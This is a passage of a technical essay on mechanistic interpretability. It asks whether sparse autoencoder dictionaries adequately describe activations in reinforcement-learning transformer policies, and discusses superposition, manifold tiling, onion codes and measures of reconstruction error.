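# Are sparse linear dictionaries an adequate description of activations in transformer policies trained by reinforcement learning?

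## The assumption and the terms it rests on

A sparse linear dictionary is a set of fixed directions used to describe a neural network's activations, the long lists of numbers the network computes from each input. It expresses each list as a sum of a few of those directions, each multiplied by a positive number. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain trained networks through their internal computations, and researchers developed it mostly on language models. Whether it also works for transformers that learned to choose actions from reward depends on how those networks store information and on what counts as a good description.

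### Policies, rewards and episodes

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each step an agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The rule that leads from observation to action is the policy. For a game with a fixed list of moves, the policy is usually a neural network whose last layer computes one score per move, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits $\ell_a$ into probabilities:

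$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\ell_a}}{\sum_b e^{\ell_b}}$$

An episode is one run from a starting state to an end. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, and the value of a state is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps following its policy. OpenAI's primer *Part 1* also defines the advantage of an action as the expected return after taking it, minus the value of the state. A positive advantage means the action does better than the policy's average choice.

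For example, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a small transformer to play a board game called the Game of Hidden Rules. The board starts with nine objects that vary in shape, colour and position, and each move assigns one object to one of four buckets. A hidden rule determines whether the move is accepted. The environment draws one of two rules at the start of each episode. Under one rule, circles belong in bucket 0 and triangles in bucket 3. Under the other, circles belong in bucket 1 and triangles in bucket 2, and stars and squares change buckets too. Accepted objects leave the board, and the aim is to clear it with as few rejections as possible.

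The agent never observes which rule is in force, so its first move is a guess between two mappings. Even an ideal player therefore averages half a rejected move per episode. The response to the first move reveals which mapping applies. A rejection leaves the board unchanged, but the agent can then expect fewer errors. A network that plays well must encode in its activations the difference between the situations before and after a rejection, and a good description of the activations should include it.

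Several kinds of training produce such policies. In self-play with search, a network plays against itself while a search procedure looks several moves ahead, and training shifts the network's move probabilities towards the search results. The chess network Leela learned this way. In actor-critic training, a critic estimates the value of each state, and each update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Language models trained by reinforcement learning are also policies. The observation is the text so far, each possible next token is an action, and the reward usually comes when the answer is complete.

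Many of these systems begin with imitation. Tan and colleagues first trained their agent to copy successful moves from a scripted generator. Afterwards, it picked a legal object 99.97% of the time but chose the same bucket as the script only 57.6% of the time, so it had learned the format of the game but little about finding the rule. They then trained it for ten thousand episodes with an actor-critic method.

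Robot policies such as OpenVLA and π0.5, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, serve here only as a comparison because they learned mostly by imitating recorded demonstrations. An imitation policy learns to reproduce the actions in a fixed set of recordings. Its training objective has no term for the expected return from a state, and it learns from the states the demonstrators reached, which can differ from those its own actions lead to. A dictionary that works on an imitation policy may therefore fail on a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

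### Layers, positions and sites

A transformer reads a sequence of tokens. The board-game agent's tokens are the coordinates and attributes of each object, up to eight earlier rounds with their outcomes, and markers that prompt the next part of the move. The network keeps a vector at each token position. In this agent, the vector has 256 numbers, and six layers update it in turn. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the existing vector, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes it as the "main thoroughfare for information flow" in the architecture.

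The agent composes its move in steps, first the object's horizontal coordinate $u$, then the vertical coordinate $v$, then the bucket $k$:

$$\pi(u, v, k \mid s) = P(u \mid s)\,P(v \mid s, u)\,P(k \mid s, u, v)$$

Each factor comes from the vector at its own marker token, so an experimenter knows in advance where the choice of bucket has to appear.

The site is the layer and token positions from which a researcher takes activations. Tan and colleagues used the three decision markers. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) fits a separate dictionary for each chosen layer of its robot policies, always on the residual stream after a complete block. The choice of site may well change whether a dictionary is judged adequate. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that an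 earlier study of robot policies averaged all tokens of a camera frame into one vector before fitting, and classed at most one dictionary entry in ten as general; most of the others fired only on a narrow set of episodes or scenes. Ahmed and colleagues fitted their dictionary to every token separately and found many entries whose meaning held on new episodes. They also changed the procedure for naming entries, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the site.

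### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns the dictionary from recorded activations, without labels. Let $x$ be an activation with $d$ numbers. The encoder computes a code $z$ with $m$ numbers, where $m$ is usually several times larger than $d$, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from it:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, u_i$$

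The ReLU function replaces negative numbers by zero, which allows most entries of the code to be exactly zero. Each entry $z_i$ is a latent, and the unit vector $u_i$ is its direction in the dictionary. Fitting the SAE means minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i$$

over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error, the second is a charge on every latent in use, and a larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer latents on. A common variant, TopK, does without the charge and simply keeps the $k$ largest entries of the code; *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) keeps 64 of 2,048 on a robot policy. Tan and colleagues added a further term to the loss, the squared error of a linear map that predicts the agent's logits from the code. Their dictionary thus had a direct incentive to keep whatever decides the action, which makes its success weaker evidence for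 dictionaries fitted to activations alone.

Only the decoder is linear. It reconstructs the activation as a weighted sum once the code is fixed, but the choice of which latents are on is nonlinear because it uses ReLU or TopK. The relation between the board and the code can be more complicated still, because the policy's layers up to the site lie between them. A linear dictionary can therefore be adequate even if the agent needs its whole history to work out the current rule. Its adequacy depends on how the activation represents the rule once the agent has worked it out.

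### Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis

The reason to expect such sums to fit activations comes largely from *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), which proposes that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space. A feature here is a variable the network has computed about its input. Under this linear representation hypothesis, features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $w_i$ produce the activation $\sum_i a_i w_i$. The paper's main argument for the hypothesis is that layers consist largely of linear maps, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a feature in one step if the feature lies along a direction. Any other format would take more layers to read.

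A network uses superposition when it stores more features than its activation space has dimensions. A space of $d$ dimensions has only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $d$. Features on nearly perpendicular directions interfere slightly, which a network can tolerate if few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and they call it "very unclear" what generalises to real networks.

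They also explain why we shouldn't expect single coordinates of the residual stream to mean anything. Multiplying the stream by any invertible matrix, and undoing the multiplication in the weights that read from it, changes the coordinates but leaves the policy the same, so the directions have to be learned.

The number of features an activation can hold depends on how later computation recovers them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng) distinguishes linear representation, where features add up to the activation, from linear accessibility, where a linear map can recover each feature. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are on at once, on the order of $k \log(m/k)$ dimensions are enough for nonlinear recovery. The paper proves that linear recovery requires a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as $k^2$. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by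 a threshold, so a dictionary could contain the right directions even if its encoder cannot identify which of them are on.

The claim that networks represent features as directions leaves open how many features it covers. Smith (2024), in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form, in which some or many of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, in which all or nearly all of them are. Smith considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. The distinction matters for policies because, if only the weak form holds, a dictionary can find hundreds of genuine features and still be unable to represent the one that determines the policy's action.

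Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, raise a different objection, that almost nothing could refute the weak form. Language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, for example, but a defender can reply that the weak form covers only some features and that weekdays are not among them. Lee and colleagues propose that every claim specify the model, the location in it, the feature and the data. Their best illustration is a transformer that learned to predict moves from records of the board game Othello, without any reward. Linear probes, which are small linear models that predict a known variable from activations, classified discs as black or white with only 62 to 75% accuracy. On the same network, changing the variable to whether a disc belonged to the current player or the opponent raised accuracy to 99%.

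A sum can also fail to show which features belong to the same object, a limitation that *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises when it asks whether representations contain structure beyond a "bag of features". If the latents for circle, square, red and blue are all on, that list doesn't show which of the two objects is red. The problem is mild at the board-game agent's decision markers, since the move concerns one object, but it could be serious at a site that summarises the whole board.

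### Two senses of "local"

A claim about linearity can be local in two senses. The sense relevant here is "at a chosen site, over the states the policy visits", so an adequate dictionary must use one set of directions for every board in every episode. The other sense, from calculus, is "in a small neighbourhood of one activation". Changing an activation $x$ by a small amount $\delta$ changes the logits by roughly $J(x)\,\delta$, where $J(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives at $x$. This holds for practically any neural network, whatever its features, and the matrix generally differs from one activation to the next. An experiment in which small changes to an activation have proportional effects is therefore no evidence for a dictionary that spans all the states.

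The phrase "the states the policy visits" also restricts the assumption. Tan and colleagues recorded activations while the finished agent played with fixed weights. An agent that plays well rarely reaches a board after five rejections in a row, so a dictionary fitted to its games is based on few such boards. During reinforcement learning, the visited states also shift as the policy improves. *SAEPO* (2026) describes a method that fits an SAE to a language model before reinforcement learning and keeps it frozen throughout. Such a dictionary describes the earlier policy, so researchers need to check whether it still fits the later one.

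### Three senses of "adequate"

A dictionary is adequate as a reconstruction when the residual $x - \hat{x}$ is small. The usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the mean squared residual divided by the variance of the activations.

A dictionary can be adequate for behaviour. To test this, the experimenter replaces $x$ with $\hat{x}$, then either runs the remaining layers and compares the action probabilities or lets the altered policy play whole episodes.

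A dictionary can also be adequate in the sense that its latents correspond to the variables the policy computes with. This is the most demanding requirement and the one most users of dictionaries care about, because they want to read the latents as an account of how the policy decides. Lee and colleagues make a related distinction between features that can be decoded from an activation and features that the network uses.

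A perfect reconstruction preserves behaviour because the later layers receive the same vector, but even a small error can change behaviour if it falls along a direction to which the logits are very sensitive. Even a perfect reconstruction does not guarantee correspondence, and Smith sketches a simple case that shows this.

Suppose a network stores coloured shapes, with three colours and three shapes. Each colour has a unit vector $c_i$ and each shape a unit vector $s_j$, all six perpendicular to one another, and the activation for an object is $x = c_i + s_j$. The dictionary that matches the network has six directions and describes each object with two latents, both at strength 1. Now take a dictionary with nine directions, one for every combination of colour and shape:

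$$u_{ij} = \frac{c_i + s_j}{\sqrt{2}}$$

It describes each object with a single latent at strength $\sqrt{2}$. An ordinary encoder can produce this code because $(c_i + s_j)\cdot x - 1$ equals 1 for the right combination and 0 or −1 for all the others, so ReLU leaves exactly one latent on. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly and leave behaviour unchanged. But the sparsity penalty is $2\lambda$ for the matching dictionary and about $1.41\lambda$ for the other, so the wrong dictionary has the lower loss whenever the SAE has room for nine entries. No latent in that dictionary represents red, so if the next layer sorts objects by colour, the dictionary lacks the variable that layer uses.

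For the board-game agent, the answer is not known in advance. One latent fires at the start of episodes when the agent sends a circle to bucket 1, a move that succeeds about half the time. The latent might represent a variable of the policy, something like "try the second rule first", or it might equally represent a memorised combination of circle, bucket 1 and no feedback yet. We cannot tell which from reconstruction error.

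### First attempts on agents

Work on the internals of transformer agents began before anyone fitted dictionaries to them. In 2023 *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)* introduced MemoryDT, a three-layer decision transformer. Such a model learns by supervised prediction to reproduce the actions in recorded episodes, given the return that each episode should reach. MemoryDT's recordings came from an agent trained by reinforcement learning on a gridworld memory task. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023) then found extensive structure in its embedding space that mirrored properties of the gridworld. *Interpretability in Action* (2024) studied VPT, a Minecraft agent with 250 million parameters whose base model learned by imitating videos of human play. The trial of an SAE on a toy reinforcement learning agent came in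 *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability in Reinforcement Learning Models* (DuPlessie, 2024). The agent, which plays Ms. Pacman, was a small convolutional deep Q network, which estimates the return of each action, and not a transformer. DuPlessie fitted a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, 50 of them active at a time, to the 512 activations of the network's final layer over 20,000 games. Some latents had a readable meaning. For example, one fired whenever the player was losing its last life, when the game ignores the controls. However, about 80% of the latents never fired in 1,000 test games, which leaves roughly 410 live ones, fewer than the layer has dimensions. With 50 active at once, the average live latent is active in about 12% of frames, above the 10% at which DuPlessie considers a latent unlikely to be interpretable. The trial found readable directions in a network trained on reward,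 but there was no sign that the dictionary had recovered more features than the layer has dimensions.

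## Which shapes a sparse linear dictionary can describe

A latent like the one for the last life in Ms. Pacman suits a variable that is either present or absent. A policy may also need continuous variables, such as a heading or a joint angle, and a network can represent the values of such a variable along a curve in activation space. How well a dictionary describes that curve depends on which points its decoder can output.

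### A union of cones

The decoder can only add positive multiples of its active directions to the fixed vector $b_{\text{dec}}$. With one latent active, the reachable points form a ray from $b_{\text{dec}}$. With two, they form the flat wedge between two rays, and with three, a solid cone with three sides. Each choice of at most $k$ active latents gives one such cone, and the decoder's full range is the union of these cones. A dictionary with 2,048 latents and 64 active has about $10^{122}$ cones, although its encoder may never select most of them.

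Each cone lies in a linear subspace of at most $k$ dimensions. A curve that spans more than $k$ dimensions cannot fit in one cone, so the set of active latents has to change along the curve. Cones also extend outward without limit, so a single latent can represent a feature that grows stronger or weaker in a fixed direction, but a feature whose direction varies needs several latents.

Two directions span a plane when their coefficients can take either sign, but they reach only a wedge of it when their strengths must be positive. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in support of block-sparse featurizers, which switch whole subspaces on and off and allow both signs within them. An ordinary SAE can cover the plane with four latents, two pointing in opposite directions along each of two axes.

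### A circle and its many dictionaries

Suppose a policy stores a heading $\theta$ as the point $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ in a plane of activation space, with all headings equally common and $b_{\text{dec}} = 0$. The total variance is then 1.

Take $N$ evenly spaced directions and allow one active latent. Each direction serves the arc within $\pi/N$ on either side of it. For a point at angle $\varphi$ from its direction, the best strength is $\cos\varphi$, which leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. The average over the arc is the fraction of variance unexplained:

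$$\frac{N}{2\pi}\int_{-\pi/N}^{\pi/N} \sin^2\varphi \, d\varphi = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/N)}{4\pi/N}$$

With two active latents, a dictionary of $N$ evenly spaced directions can rebuild any point on the circle exactly, as a positive combination of the two directions on either side of it. The two latents' strengths add up to $\tan(\pi/N)/(\pi/N)$ on average.

| Directions | Unexplained, one latent on | Mean sum of strengths, two on, exact |
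|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18% | 1.27 |
| 8 | 5% | 1.05 |
| 24 | 0.6% | 1.01 |

With four directions, plus and minus each axis, an ordinary encoder computes the exact code by applying ReLU to $\cos\theta$, $-\cos\theta$, $\sin\theta$ and $-\sin\theta$. At most two latents are active at once.

The activations contain only an angle, but both dictionaries reconstruct them well. The 24-latent dictionary has an error of 0.6%, and its latents are easy to label because each covers 15 degrees of heading. A researcher who found it could easily conclude that the policy distinguishes 24 headings. A researcher who found the four-latent dictionary would instead report north, south, east and west, with no error. Good reconstruction therefore does not show that a variable is a set of separate directions.

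The last column of the table also shows why training can produce the finer dictionary. The sparsity penalty for an exact code is about 21% lower with 24 directions than with four. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version for features that fill a sphere in some subspace. If $\lambda$ is small, the best code on perpendicular axes shrinks every coefficient by $\lambda$, which leaves an error along the diagonal between the axes. Adding a latent on that diagonal reduces the error by more than any penalty it adds, even though the axes alone could reconstruct everything.

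The proof assumes the best possible code for each activation and does not cover TopK. But TopK allows only a fixed number of active latents per activation, so using one latent for the heading instead of two leaves room for another feature.

The effect also appears in trained SAEs. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle, using a sparsity penalty. Adding latents kept lowering the total loss slightly until there were dozens of them.

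In higher dimensions the number of directions can grow much faster. Dalili and Mahdavi consider a feature whose activations have length $t$ and fill at least a patch of a sphere in an $r$-dimensional subspace. If only $k < r$ latents may be on, the number of directions needed to keep every error below $\varepsilon$ is at least

$$C\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(r-k)/k}$$

where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For $r = 6$ and one active latent, halving the error multiplies this bound by 32. With three active latents it only doubles, and with six, an ordinary basis suffices if coefficients may take either sign. The steep growth comes from the filled patch. For a single curve, the count with one active latent grows only in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, however many dimensions the curve winds through.

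### Sums of curved shapes

An activation usually holds several variables at once. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, therefore replace the sum of directions with an additive mixture of manifolds:

$$x = \sum_{i \in S} f_i(m_i), \qquad m_i \in \mathcal{M}_i$$

Here $\mathcal{M}_i$ is a manifold, a low-dimensional and often curved set with a point for each value of variable $i$. The map $f_i$ places the manifold in activation space, and $S$ contains the few variables present in this activation. If every manifold is a ray, the formula reduces to the linear representation hypothesis. Bhalla and colleagues offer the mixture as a model to reason with and do not claim that it holds for real networks.

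The number of latents a manifold needs depends on the dimension $r$ of the flat space it spans, which can exceed its number of free parameters. A circle has one parameter but spans a plane. By their definition, an SAE captures a manifold to precision $\varepsilon$ if one fixed group $G$ of at most $r$ latents rebuilds all of it:

$$\Big\| x - \sum_{i \in G} z_i(x)\, u_i \Big\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } x \in \mathcal{M}$$

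The definition allows only two latents for a circle, and with positive strengths two latents can reach only a wedge of the plane. Four latents can represent the circle exactly, but that code doesn't meet the definition unless the circle is far enough off-centre to fit inside one wedge.

A theorem gives conditions for capture. Let $\mu$ be the largest absolute inner product between two different directions in the dictionary, a measure called its coherence. Suppose that $r$ of the directions span exactly the manifold's subspace, that the reconstruction error on the manifold is at most $\eta$, and that

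$$\mu < \frac{1}{2r - 1}$$

Then those $r$ latents alone reconstruct the manifold to within a constant times $\eta$, because low coherence prevents other latents from substituting for the right group. In any code with error $\eta$, the total strength of the latents outside the group is at most a constant times $\eta / (1 - (2r-1)\mu)$, so dropping them adds little error.

For a plane, the bound on $\mu$ is 1/3. Neither circle dictionary above comes close to satisfying it, since the four-direction one contains opposite directions, with an inner product of −1, and neighbours in the 24-direction one have an inner product of 0.97. The theorem also assumes that the right directions are already in the dictionary, and it applies to codes computed by orthogonal matching pursuit, an idealised procedure, rather than by the trained encoder. It therefore describes what a good dictionary would achieve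 but gives little reason to expect that training finds one.

If the SAE has more latents available for a manifold than the number of dimensions the manifold spans, it can tile the manifold, with different latents active on different stretches. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish two forms of tiling. In shattering, the sets of active latents at different points barely overlap, as in the example with 24 directions and one latent active at a time. In dilution, the sets overlap heavily and several latents cover each stretch, but no group of $r$ latents accounts for the whole manifold. Both can reconstruct the manifold well, but dilution is harder to interpret because a latent neither marks a definite stretch nor serves as a coordinate for the whole manifold.

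### What trained dictionaries do with curves

Bhalla and colleagues tested which of these outcomes training produces, using synthetic data built from known shapes. They placed 48 shapes at random in a 128-dimensional space, with six versions each of eight kinds, including circles, spheres, tori and helices. Every data point was the sum of one point from each of four shapes. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents, between 3 and 25 of them active, on two million such sums. For each shape, they then picked the few latents whose directions fitted it best, switched off the others and measured how much of the shape's true contribution the chosen ones could reconstruct.

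This score peaked at about four active latents. With fewer, shapes shared latents and broke up across unrelated groups, and with many more, the SAEs moved toward dilution. The SAEs can hardly have captured the shapes fully at the peak, though, because the eight kinds of shape span 2.6 dimensions on average. Four shapes therefore need about ten latents, and four active latents allow only one per shape. The statistics of which latents fire together separated the shapes most cleanly at 8 to 16 active latents, which fits this estimate better. The benchmark is also a mild test of superposition because the 48 shapes together span at most 126 of the 128 available dimensions.

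The same researchers also studied Llama-3.1-8B, a language model trained to predict text. They collected activations at layer 19 for prompts that varied one quantity, such as "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different numbers filled in. Activations for days of the week lay near a circle, those for years near a helix and those for colours near a bowl-shaped surface. Shifting an activation from one average position to the next along such a shape changed the model's predictions smoothly. This shows that position along the curve affects the output, but it is weaker evidence that the curvature itself matters, because each step followed a straight line between neighbouring averages.

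They examined five types of SAE on these activations. All explained more than 85% of the variance, but none captured the manifolds compactly. As latents were added to the group chosen to rebuild a manifold, the share it could rebuild kept rising well after the group had more latents than the manifold has dimensions in its span. Requiring positive strengths can at most double the number of latents needed, but Bhalla and colleagues describe diluted manifolds as often occupying ten times as many latents as the dimensions they span. On the helix of years, some latents fired on years with a particular last digit, while others responded to the decade. Some of these latents may be more than arbitrary pieces of a curve, since a network may well use the last digit as a separate variable.

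Dalili and Mahdavi found a similar spread in Mistral-7B, another language model, whose activations for month names form a ring. They selected 77 SAE latents that responded to month names. The 12 that contributed most to the representation of months supplied only 28% of the total activation of the 77. Moving activations around the ring changed the model's predictions about the calendar, so the ring has some role in the model's computation.

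These results may not carry over to policies, since neither model learned from reward. But they show that a dictionary can pass the reconstruction test on a real transformer and still split up a variable that the network represents as one object.

### Latents lost to common shapes

Tiling can also make a dictionary miss features it would otherwise have found. Michaud and colleagues treat training an SAE as allocating its $N$ latents among features, where the loss is lowest when each latent goes where it reduces the loss most. A feature that is either on or off needs only one latent, and a second doesn't reduce the loss further. If all features are like that, the SAE learns the $N$ most common ones.

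Manifolds change this because every extra tile brings a small gain. Suppose the $i$-th most common feature occurs with a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on a feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it has $n$ latents. If $\alpha < \beta$, the number of features found grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta < \alpha$, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, ten times as many latents find only five times as many features. Even one manifold can greatly reduce the number of features an SAE finds. In a simulation where the most common feature was a manifold whose reconstruction improved slowly as latents were added, and all other features were on or off, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used nearly all its latents on the manifold.

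It is unclear whether real SAEs behave this way. Michaud and colleagues measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05 on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, which is low enough to cause concern. They estimate $\alpha$ at 0.5 to 0.7 from how often the latents of published language-model SAEs fire. But the frequencies they measured fall as $i^{-0.57}$ to $i^{-0.74}$, which would make $\alpha$ negative under their formula. I therefore put little weight on that estimate.

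Their best evidence against the problem comes from shapes whose size varies. When the distance from the origin ranged from 0.5 to 2, the SAEs stopped using extra latents at roughly $2r$, one for each direction along each axis. The encoder is a likely reason, because a ReLU latent needs a threshold to fire only on a narrow arc, and the same threshold gives a wider arc at a larger radius. They tested ReLU and a variant with a learned jump. TopK chooses latents by comparing them with one another, which doesn't depend on the radius, so TopK SAEs may still have the problem.

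They also looked for tiles directly, by searching SAEs fitted to the language model Gemma 2 for pairs of latents that point in almost the same direction, as neighbouring tiles should. They found few such pairs, and in one SAE they examined closely, the near-duplicates were latents that never fired. This check would detect a circle cut into 26 or more pieces, where neighbours have inner products above 0.97, but it would miss a circle cut into eight, where the inner product is 0.71.

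In a policy, a quantity present in every state, such as the agent's position, could take up latents needed to represent rare situations. In the board-game agent, a feature specific to boards after five rejections would be among the first missing from the dictionary, and its contribution would become part of the reconstruction error.

### Items stored by magnitude

Each shape so far has had its own subspace. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found a harder case, in which several items share the same directions and differ only in magnitude. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read a sequence one token at a time into a single state vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens from a vocabulary of 30. To do this, the network has to store every token and its position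 in that vector.

The obvious way to store a sequence is to give each position its own subspace. The first test for this used a learned rotation of the state, with each rotated coordinate assigned to at most one position. It replaced one position's coordinates with those from another sequence and checked whether the network repeated the original sequence with that token changed. A second test did the same for pairs of neighbouring tokens. A third added the difference between the new and old token vectors, scaled by a factor that depended on the position.

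| Units in the GRU | Separate subspaces, single tokens | Separate subspaces, token pairs | Scale set by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks solve the task at least 95% of the time, yet the subspace tests almost never work on them. The larger networks have linear codes, but scaling also works on them, probably because their gates close in order of position and a smooth scale can imitate that. Success in the last column is therefore evidence for a magnitude code only when combined with failures in the other two columns.

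Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation. In their simplified model, the state for tokens $a_1, \dots, a_L$ is

$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \gamma^{\,j-1} e(a_j), \qquad \gamma = 0.4$$

where $e(a)$ is the vector for token $a$. The first token is larger than all later ones together, so the output layer can identify it. The network receives its own output as the next input and subtracts that token, and the second token becomes the largest. A linear probe on the 64-unit networks recovered 1% of sequences, and a probe that peeled off tokens in this way recovered 97%. When the researchers trained networks of the same size without feeding back their outputs, the magnitude code disappeared and token pairs had linear subspaces.

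An SAE could reconstruct this state exactly with 30 latents, one per token, because the formula is already a sum of fixed directions with positive strengths. But no latent would represent which token is in second place. If a token occurs first and third, its latent has strength $1 + 0.16 = 1.16$, and a reader has to decode the positions from that number. The dictionary would be adequate as a reconstruction but would not match the variables the network uses.

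It would also be fragile, because in this model a residual of 1% of the variance is larger than the whole contribution of the fourth to ninth tokens. The network could therefore lose most of its sequence even when the reconstruction score is excellent. The trained GRUs don't follow the formula exactly, since the components of their state shrink at different rates, but the same risk applies.

These networks are not transformers, and they learned from correct answers instead of reward. Among the examples of linear and nonlinear codes that Lee and colleagues compile, the GRU's is the only onion code. Transformers also have less need for such a code, because attention can look up earlier tokens at their own positions. The board-game agent, for example, does not have to store its earlier rounds in one vector. Csordás and colleagues nevertheless suspect that large language models might use onion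 codes, since these models handle far more features than their residual stream has dimensions.

Normalisation does not rule out an onion code in transformers. Many transformers use LayerNorm, which rescales each activation to a standard size but preserves the relative sizes of the items in a sum. There is little direct evidence that transformers use such a code. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports signs that the magnitude of activations carries information about grammatical depth in models with standard LayerNorm, but presents this as a working hypothesis. That hypothesis also concerns the size of the whole vector, which is a much simpler code than an onion.

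### Reading latents in groups

A defender of dictionaries can accept most of this and reply that researchers should read latents together rather than one at a time. If the reconstruction is good, the code must preserve the geometry of the activations, and a researcher can recover a curve from all the latents that cover it. For the 24-direction circle, the strongest latent gives the heading to within 7.5 degrees. Even the onion can be decoded from the strengths of all 30 token latents by someone who knows the rule.

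Comparisons between dictionaries support the reply. Bhalla and colleagues found that individual latents matched poorly across SAEs, but the positions that different SAEs assigned to points along the same manifold agreed closely. The instability of individual latents, a common complaint about the method, may therefore arise partly because different SAEs tile the same curve differently. Tiling also affects how to intervene. Increasing one latent alone pushes the activation outwards along a ray, away from the curve, so changing the heading requires decreasing one latent while increasing its neighbour.

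The difficulty is to find the groups without knowing the variable in advance. Tiles on opposite sides of a circle point in opposite directions, and the axes of a plane are perpendicular, so similar directions are a poor guide. Bhalla and colleagues use the statistics of firing instead. They record each latent as on ($s_i = 1$) or off ($s_i = -1$) and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

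$$p(s) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\, s_i s_j + \sum_i h_i s_i\Big)$$

The term $h_i$ accounts for how often latent $i$ fires overall. The coupling $J_{ij}$ measures how strongly latents $i$ and $j$ depend on each other once all other latents are known, and is zero if they don't. An algorithm then groups latents that have strong couplings, positive or negative. A final check keeps only the groups whose codes vary in a few dimensions.

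The signs of the couplings are meant to indicate how the SAE represents the manifold. Latents that capture it fire together and have positive couplings. Shattering gives negative couplings, because when the latent for one tile is active the others are not, and dilution gives a mixture of signs. The exact four-direction code for the circle shows a flaw in this scheme. Its opposite directions never fire together and its perpendicular ones fire independently, so the couplings are negative or zero even though a small fixed group of latents captures the whole circle.

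Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways of measuring whether latents in the Llama activations belong together, using three known latents each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent fires given that another does, separated the three groups best, while similarity of direction failed. The test is small, with only nine latents, and gives no clear reason to prefer the Ising model to the simpler measure. Applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the method recovered temperature, colours and political bias, and found a new candidate, a scale of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues call the approach a workaround, since latents that respond to several variables blur the groups.

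In a policy, latents could also fire together because of the agent's behaviour. Under the first rule of the board game, a good agent sends circles to bucket 0, so a latent for circles and a latent for that bucket would often fire together. This would not show that shape and bucket lie on one manifold. An experimenter could break the link by varying the boards or forcing unusual moves.

Fitting a flexible nonlinear map from activations to variables would avoid the need for grouping, but such a map can find structure that the network does not use. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) compared linear and nonlinear maps by intervening on a network through them and checking whether its output changed as predicted. The nonlinear maps scored almost perfectly throughout training, regardless of how well the network performed, while the linear maps' scores followed the network's performance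 more closely. The paper presents this as an intuitive reason to favour linear maps, without a formal argument. The linear maps also sometimes scored above the network's accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

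## What the dictionary leaves out

When a few common shapes take up an SAE's latents, the features left without latents end up in the residual $x - \hat{x}$. The residual also contains the encoder's mistakes and anything that a short sum of directions can't express. Interpreting these contents is much harder than measuring the residual's size, which is easy.

### Measuring the error

With $\mu$ for the mean activation, the formula for the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is

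$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2}$$

A perfect reconstruction has an FVU of 0, and always predicting the mean $\mu$ gives an FVU of 1, so an SAE with an FVU above 1 reconstructs activations worse than the mean does. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) reports an FVU of about 1.93 for an image model on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. Steering that model through the latents lowered its accuracy.

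*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) defines the score slightly differently, with the variance of the residual in the numerator instead of its mean square. This version ignores any error that is the same for every input, so a reconstruction that is always off by the same vector would count as perfect.

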